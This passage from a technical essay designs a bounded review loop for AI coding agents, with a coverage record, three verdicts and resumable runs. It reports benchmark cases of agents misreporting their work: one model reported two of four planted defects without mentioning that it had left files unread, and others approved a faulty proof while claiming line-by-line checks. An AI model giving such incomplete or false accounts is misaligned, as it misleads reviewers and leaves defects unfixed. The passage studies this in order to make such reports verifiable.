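| 95% | Keeps only the last 2 turns, the current state of the project and the 3 files used most recently |

An outline keeps the names and parameters of functions but removes the code inside them. One defect planted in the OverclaimBench release check is a function that handles a batch of accounts but checks the user's permission only for the first. Its outline would be the same with or without the defect. The harness removes less from source files in folders named `src`, but if the file were anywhere else, an agent that missed the defect on first reading could no longer find it in its history.

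The summaries can lose such details too. The harness instructs the model to preserve file paths, names, errors, decisions and the results of tool calls, while cutting the text to between a tenth and a quarter of its length.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless report that agents handled long contexts remarkably well, in projects of up to a million tokens. Their harness restores the full text of a file whenever the agent requests it, which probably helps a lot when the agent knows what it needs. It helps less in a review, where the agent may have no reason to reopen a file that it treats as finished.

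Liu and colleagues went further and deleted every tool result except the latest. The agent's reasoning stayed in the history, so the agent could still use any fact it had written down. Keeping the earlier results cost more and left accuracy about the same. Deleting them suits a search for one answer, because the agent has a specific target and can note each clue as it finds it. The result may not carry over to defects that an agent can see only by comparing two files.

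Agents can also lose their instructions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration time early in their runs and later broke them. The researchers blame compaction, but they did not run the agents without it. Weak evidence suggests that lost context was not the agents' main problem. A fault in the harness forced 14 restarts in one project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost part of its history each time, yet the two papers were similarly poor and failed in similar ways.

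In OverclaimBench, agents failed to report 16.8 per cent of the defects for which they had read all the evidence. Some of that evidence may have left the context before the agent wrote its report, since the researchers count a line as read even if it later drops out. But a long context can't explain every such case. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual approval, in some runs the model approved it and restated the wrong step in its correct form, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one it was given. The 16.8 per cent therefore probably includes both lost and misread evidence, and the experiment doesn't show how much of each.

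## Designing a bounded loop that reports what it did not cover

Agents leave files unread for several reasons, and raising a limit removes only one of them. But the harness handles every tool result, so it can keep its own record of what the agent has read. Smyth and colleagues calculated coverage from tool results after their runs had ended, but a harness can calculate it while the agent works and include it in the report.

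### The loop, line by line

The following version of the earlier pseudocode is meant for reviews of a fixed set of files. It reserves a turn and some time for the report, and returns a list of what the agent did not read.

```
 1  stop_at = min(clock() + DEADLINE, OUTER_END - MARGIN)
 2  record = load_saved() or new_record(list_files(SCOPE))
 3  history = [instructions, task, record.pending()]
 4  turns = 0;  reminders = 0
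 5  while true:
 6      if turns >= CAP - REPORT_TURNS:        reason = "turn cap";       break
 7      if clock() >= stop_at - REPORT_TIME:   reason = "deadline";       break
 8      reply = call_model(history, timeout = fit(MODEL_TIMEOUT))
 9      turns = turns + 1
10      if reply timed out:                    continue
11      history.append(reply)
12      for request in first(K, reply.tool_requests):
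13          result = run_tool(request, timeout = fit(TOOL_TIMEOUT))
14          history.append(result)
15          record.update(request, result)
16      save(record)
17      if reply has no tool requests:
18          if record.pending() is empty:      reason = "finished";       break
19          if reminders == MAX_REMINDERS:     reason = "model stopped";  break
20          reminders = reminders + 1
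21          history.append(record.pending())
22  report = call_model(history + [write_report], no tools, timeout = stop_at - clock())
23  record.add(report.findings)
24  save(record)
25  deliver(verdict(record), reason, record, report.text)
26  exit(EXIT_CODE[verdict(record)])
```

`pending()` lists the files the agent can still read, and `fit()` shortens a timeout so that the call ends before the time reserved for the report begins. A token budget would add another check next to lines 6 and 7.

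Line 1 sets the deadline for the whole run, which is either the developer's own deadline or a moment shortly before the platform ends the process, whichever comes first. The developer has to look up the platform's actual setting. KodeKloud's *Timeout for Jobs and Steps* notes that users can replace a build job's six-hour default with a shorter limit for the job or for a single step.

The harness can't rely on a warning from the platform. According to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation*, a machine canceling a step sends an interrupt signal, then a termination signal after 7.5 seconds, and kills the process 2.5 seconds later. Those ten seconds are enough time to save a file, but not to finish a model call that takes 15. The signals also go to the step's entry process, which is often a shell, so the harness may not receive them.

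Suppose the review runs on AWS Lambda, which has a 15-minute limit. Reserving one minute as a margin and two for the report leaves 12 minutes for reading, enough for 22 files at 65 seconds per iteration. The earlier version read 24 files before the platform killed it, but the user got no report.

Lines 6 and 7 end the reading while a turn and some time remain for the report. If a developer sets a cap of 50 because the agent reads two of the 100 files per turn, the agent requests the last two files in its fiftieth reply. The original loop fetches them, adds them to the history and stops, so the model never receives them and has no turn left to write its report. The caller gets only the text of the fiftieth reply. With a cap of 52 and `REPORT_TURNS` set to 1, the agent has 50 turns for reading, one in which it can finish without requesting another tool, and one for the report.

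In UK AISI's Inspect, a developer can create such a reserve by limiting only the block of code that does the reading. Inspect can also suspend the token limit for a block, and its manual gives the example of a summary that uses many tokens. That block then needs its own limit.

*Timeout-Aware Agent Design*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, suggests setting the time reserve by measuring how long the report step takes. The developer takes the 99th percentile, which only one run in a hundred exceeds, and adds 20 per cent. If the 99th percentile is 100 seconds, the reserve is 120 seconds.

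Every model and tool call has a timeout. aidaemon, a personal agent that people use through chat apps, times out model calls after 360 seconds by default. A call that times out at line 10 still uses a turn, so the cap also limits retries, unless the library making the call retries on its own. Line 12 runs at most K tools per reply. The harness answers any further requests with an error, and the model can repeat them in its next turn.

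Line 16 saves the record after every turn, to storage that survives the process. The agent can store a finding at any time through one of its tools, so a crash doesn't destroy findings already stored. tianpan.co recommends saving after every model call and tool result, but says the overhead is often not worth it for runs under 30 seconds.

Lines 17 to 21 handle a model that stops on its own. If files are still pending, the harness lists them and lets the model continue, up to a fixed number of times. aidaemon goes further when the model puts off its work without using any tool, and requires a tool request in the next reply. It drops this requirement after several attempts because some questions need no tools. In a review, a reminder might lead the agent to open the remaining files without examining them closely.

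The last model call has no tools, so the model can only write. Its reply includes any findings it has not yet stored, and line 23 adds these to the record. If the call fails, the harness still delivers the stored findings and the coverage totals, without a summary.

The stop reason, which reaches the caller in either case, should describe how the reading ended, and developers should not reuse it to mean that the task succeeded. When a model call times out after certain actions outside the program, aidaemon sends the user a prepared reply and marks the task as completed. That is reasonable if the action was the whole task, but in a file review the same rule would hide the fact that the run was cut short.

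### The coverage record

At the start, the harness lists every file in scope and marks each one as "skipped", with the reason "not reached". Only evidence from the run can change this status. If the process dies, the saved record can therefore understate what the agent read but should not overstate it. After a while, part of the record might look like this:

| File | Lines | Lines delivered | Status | Reason |
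|---|---|---|---|---|
| login.py | 210 | 210 | Read | |
| export.py | 4,800 | 2,000 | Partly read | Tool result cut at 2,000 lines |
| payments.py | 330 | 0 | Failed | Tool timed out after 300 seconds |
| refunds.py | 150 | 0 | Skipped | Not reached |

The harness has to build its list of files from the repository before any filter removes them. Evron describes a vulnerable file that three of OpenAnt's filters would each exclude: it has no file extension, sits in a test folder and lies outside the proposed change. The filters for test folders and unchanged files each leave a note in the output. The extension filter runs first and leaves no note, so the other two never process the file and the output has no record of it. If the harness lists the file before filtering, the file still appears as skipped, whichever filter removed it.

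A user may reasonably exclude images or copies of other people's code. Those files are then out of scope, and the report lists their number and the reason for excluding them. A file that the harness leaves out under its own rules, such as a size limit, stays in scope and counts as skipped.

The harness marks a file as read only when all its lines have been in the input of a model call that returned a reply. Fetching the file is not enough, as the two files at the end of the 50-turn run show. If a search returns one line of a file, the harness marks the file as partly read. Smyth and colleagues' looser rule would count that file as touched. Their rule suits a study designed to avoid accusing agents unfairly, but it is too lenient for a clean report.

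Tracking what the agent has read is easy if it opens files only through a file-reading tool. If it uses a command line, one command can print parts of many files, and the harness has to identify which file each line came from. It can do this by looking for lines that appear in only one file, as Smyth and colleagues did, but should then leave repeated lines, such as a closing bracket, out of the coverage figure. It also has to collect the subagents' records, which the command-line tools in the study stored in different ways.

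A developer may not have to rewrite an existing loop to keep such a record. Strands Agents, for example, emits an event before and after each tool call, and a small program can use these events to update the record. The harness can also note when compaction removes a file's text from the history, since the model may no longer have the text of a file marked "read".

The harness then writes the totals into the report. This follows Evron's recommendation to list every skipped file, function or finding in the report with the reason, and to record errors, timeouts and unreadable model replies as "not analyzed". The model may add a summary below the totals but can't change them. If the summary wrongly describes the review as complete, the reader can see that the totals contradict it.

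### Three verdicts

The harness derives the verdict from the record:

```
verdict(record):
    if record has findings:              return "findings"
    if every file in scope is "read":    return "clean"
    return "incomplete"
```

The loop can return a clean verdict only if it has read every file in full. It reports anything unforeseen, such as a status the developer forgot to handle, as "incomplete".

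This is a fail-safe default, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975 for access to computer systems. A system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. If it allows everything that no rule forbids, a mistake in the rules lets people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Evron applies the principle to coverage, saying that a scanner should analyse or flag code by default and give a reason whenever it skips some.

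The harness passes the verdict to the build server as an exit code, the number that a program returns when it ends. Build servers treat 0 as success:

| Verdict | Condition | Exit code | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No findings, every file in scope read | 0 | Passes |
| Findings | At least one finding, whatever the coverage | 10 | Fails |
| Incomplete | No findings, at least one file not fully read | 20 | Fails |
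| None | The program crashed or the platform killed it | Any other | Fails |

Many tools return exit code 1 when they have findings. A Python program also returns 1 when it crashes with an unhandled error, so a separate code avoids confusing a crash with a completed scan. Developers also need to check that the exit code reaches the build server. If a shell command pipes the scan's output into a log program, it normally returns the log program's code, which is 0 even if the scan returned 20.

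An incomplete run with findings gets the verdict "findings", because the findings need attention first, but its heading also gives the coverage, for example "2 issues found in 75 of 100 files. Review incomplete." In one of the security audits in OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-terra touched 75 of the 100 files, reported two of the four planted defects and did not mention the gap in coverage. A reader could easily take the two findings for the full list, fix them and release the service with the other two defects still in it. The coverage should also be a separate field in the machine-readable output, so a team that has accepted the known findings can still see that the review was incomplete.

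### The 54-file review, reported two ways

On the slow day in the timing example, each iteration takes 65 seconds. The developer has extended the deadline to 32 minutes and reserved two of them for the report, so the agent still reads 54 of the 100 files. It finds no defects in them.

| Misleading report | Corrected report |
|---|---|
| **Security review** | **Security review: INCOMPLETE** |
| No issues found. | No issues found in the 54 files read. |
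| | In scope: 100 files. Read: 54. Partly read: 0. Skipped: 46. Failed: 0. |
| | Reading stopped at the deadline, after 27 completed turns. |
| | The 46 skipped files are listed in coverage.json. |
| | To review them, run the command again with `--resume`. |
| Exit code 0 | Exit code 20 |

The agent did the same work in both cases. The corrected report could also list all 46 names itself, but a long list may make the verdict hard to find. Under Evron's test, a separate file counts as disclosure if the report points to it.

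### Resuming the review

When the loop resumes, line 2 loads the saved record, and the agent starts with the 46 remaining files. Reading them takes 23 turns, or about 25 minutes at the slow speed, so the second run finishes before the deadline. The report then covers all 100 files.

The harness has to check that a stored result still applies before reusing it. It can store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes whenever the file does. Files with a new hash go back to "skipped". Evron recommends tying stored results to everything else that can affect them, including the harness version. For an agent, this includes the model and the instructions. VulnHunter's resume option did not check whether stored results still applied.

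Defects that span several files are harder to handle. If a defect is visible only from two files together, and they are a random pair from the 100, there is about a 50 per cent chance that the agent read one in the first run and the other in the second. An agent that resumes with an empty history would then never see both files together, even though the record shows full coverage. Saving the history helps, but it adds tokens to every later call. Another option, which uses fewer tokens, is to save a short note on each file, such as which data it receives and which functions it calls, and give the agent those notes when it resumes. However, notes can omit the detail that matters, as can summaries made during compaction.

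A program that resumes reviews automatically is an outer loop and needs its own limit. One simple rule is to resume only if the last run fully read at least one more file. If the repository doesn't change, the number of remaining files then falls before each resume, so the process must end.

### What the reading order leaves out

The order of the files determines which 46 go unread. If the agent works alphabetically and the review runs every night under the same deadline, it reads the same 54 files each time and never reaches the rest. If it started with the files it had gone longest without reading, it would cover all 100 in two nights.

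Ordering by risk is better for a single run, because the agent reads the most suspicious files first. But over many runs, as with alphabetical order, it may never reach the files at the bottom of the list. A mixed order avoids this. For instance, the agent could read the 40 riskiest files every night and use the remaining 14 places to rotate through the other 60, which takes five nights. Evron similarly recommends keeping uncertain code in scope at a lower priority, and acknowledges that a fixed budget will still cut some of it, but says the cuts will be visible.

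A fixed order also helps an attacker who knows it. Evron warns that a hostile code author can satisfy or avoid any selection rule. Choosing some files at random makes it harder to predict which ones the agent will leave out.

### Whether provider delays count

A developer may not want a slow provider to use up the agent's time. aidaemon adds up the time lost to timed-out model calls so that it can exclude that time from the run's budget. With its default timeout, five such calls would extend a 30-minute run to an hour. The method also excludes only timed-out calls, so the agent would still lose the 46 files on the slow day in the example, when every call succeeds but takes longer.

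All delays count equally for a person waiting for the result or a platform about to kill the process, so `stop_at` should always use ordinary clock time. A developer who wants to exclude provider delays can add a working limit, which has to be shorter than the ordinary deadline, as in UK AISI's example.

### Setting the cap from past runs

tianpan.co suggests setting a timeout from past runs as well, at the 99th percentile of their total time plus a margin. The runs should come from production, because test runs often skip slow steps such as starting the service. According to the post, starting up can take 75 seconds of a 300-second budget before the agent does any useful work.

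The advice would work for a turn cap too, but it needs some caution. A developer with only 20 past runs can't estimate how many turns the longest one in a hundred will need. The percentile will also be too low if an earlier cap cut off the longest runs. A tighter limit can have serious drawbacks, as the 75th-percentile cap on coding agents showed.

For a file review, it makes more sense to calculate the cap from the number of files and use past runs only to estimate how many files the agent reads per turn. A fixed cap based on past reviews of small repositories would cut off a review of a large one. If the agent usually reads two files per turn but sometimes averages only 1.6, a review of 100 files needs up to 63 turns for reading and two to finish, so the cap should be 65. For 200 files, it should be 127.

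### Whether an incomplete review should block a release

The exit codes above block the release by default. Massacci, a researcher at the University of Trento, points out that the fail-safe default assumes that denied access is a safe state. Blocking a release likewise assumes that not releasing is safe. This is usually true of a new feature, since the old version keeps running. But if the release repairs a vulnerability that attackers are already using, delaying it may be more dangerous than releasing it with 46 files unread.

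One solution is to block the release by default and let a named person override the block with a recorded reason. The override should allow the release without changing the verdict, so that the report still reads "incomplete" if someone later investigates an incident. Alternatively, a team could block the release only when certain files are unread, such as those that handle passwords or payments, and otherwise allow it with a warning. This depends on the team knowing where its risks are.

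Partial results suit tasks that only read data. tianpan.co distinguishes these from tasks that change something, such as making a payment, which an agent should start only if it has time to finish. If the same agent reviews the code and then publishes the release, the deadline may cut the review short but should not interrupt the publishing.

### Tested and untested measures

The parts of this design have very different support:

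| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Timeouts, a cap and a deadline | Follows from the arithmetic, if the harness can interrupt every call |
| Calculating coverage from tool results | Smyth and colleagues used it in all their runs, but did not test its effect on readers |
| Stating in a tool result what is missing | Reduced most kinds of unsupported claims in Jeffries' experiment on one system |
| Showing the agent its remaining budget | Helped in several experiments, though not with every model |
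| Handing in unfinished work at the cap | Avoided most of the loss in replayed coding runs; untested for reviews |
| Separating "not analyzed" from "clean" | Evron derived it from faults in real scanners and did not measure its effect |
| Reserving time for the report and saving progress | Practitioners' advice, without measurements |
| Reminders about unread files, the three verdicts, rotating the order | Reasoning only |

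Some of the untested measures are more uncertain than others. A harness built to withhold the clean verdict when a file is unread will do so every time if its code is correct. But nobody can deduce how agents and people will react, for example whether agents will respond to reminders by reading carefully.

### When every report carries a warning

People who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. Agents left at least one file untouched in about two-thirds of the OverclaimBench runs, so on tasks like those most reports would be marked incomplete. A team might then configure its build server to ignore exit code 20, and incomplete analyses would look clean again.

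The best remedy is to make incomplete reviews rare. If the harness resumes a truncated review once before it reports to anyone, the review on the slow day in the example ends with a complete report after about an hour and no warning. Agreeing to exclude files that no reviewer needs to read, such as an image, also helps, because one such file could otherwise make every review incomplete. If warnings remain frequent, the cap is probably too low or the deadline too short for the repository, and the stop reasons will show which.

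The wording may also matter. Readers can easily ignore a general notice that the review "may be incomplete", because that is true of every review. They can act on a specific one, such as "payments.py not read: tool timed out".

### Files read but not understood

A coverage record shows which text reached the model, but not how the model interpreted it. Smyth and colleagues tested models on a single faulty proof. The models that approved it claimed that every step was justified and that they had checked the argument line by line, even though the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. A coverage record would have correctly listed that file as read.

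Coverage is still worth recording, because agents almost never reported a defect whose evidence they had not fully read. But the report should use "read" rather than "checked" or "safe". Evron advises users to interpret any clean report as "no finding was produced".

Developers can test how useful a full reading is by planting defects in a copy of their code and counting how many the agent reports. Smyth and colleagues registered every file and line needed to identify each planted defect, and their checks are easy to copy. A model given only the relevant files should report the defect, but should not report it after the developer removes it. Every registered file should also be necessary to find the defect. If the agent then misses a defect in a full review, developers can check the record to see whether the model received the evidence.

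Evron proposes a related test of the harness. The developer changes something that doesn't affect how the code runs, such as a file's name, its folder or a comment, and checks whether the finding is still there. If renaming a file makes the finding disappear before the model runs, the harness caused the loss, and a better model would not fix it.
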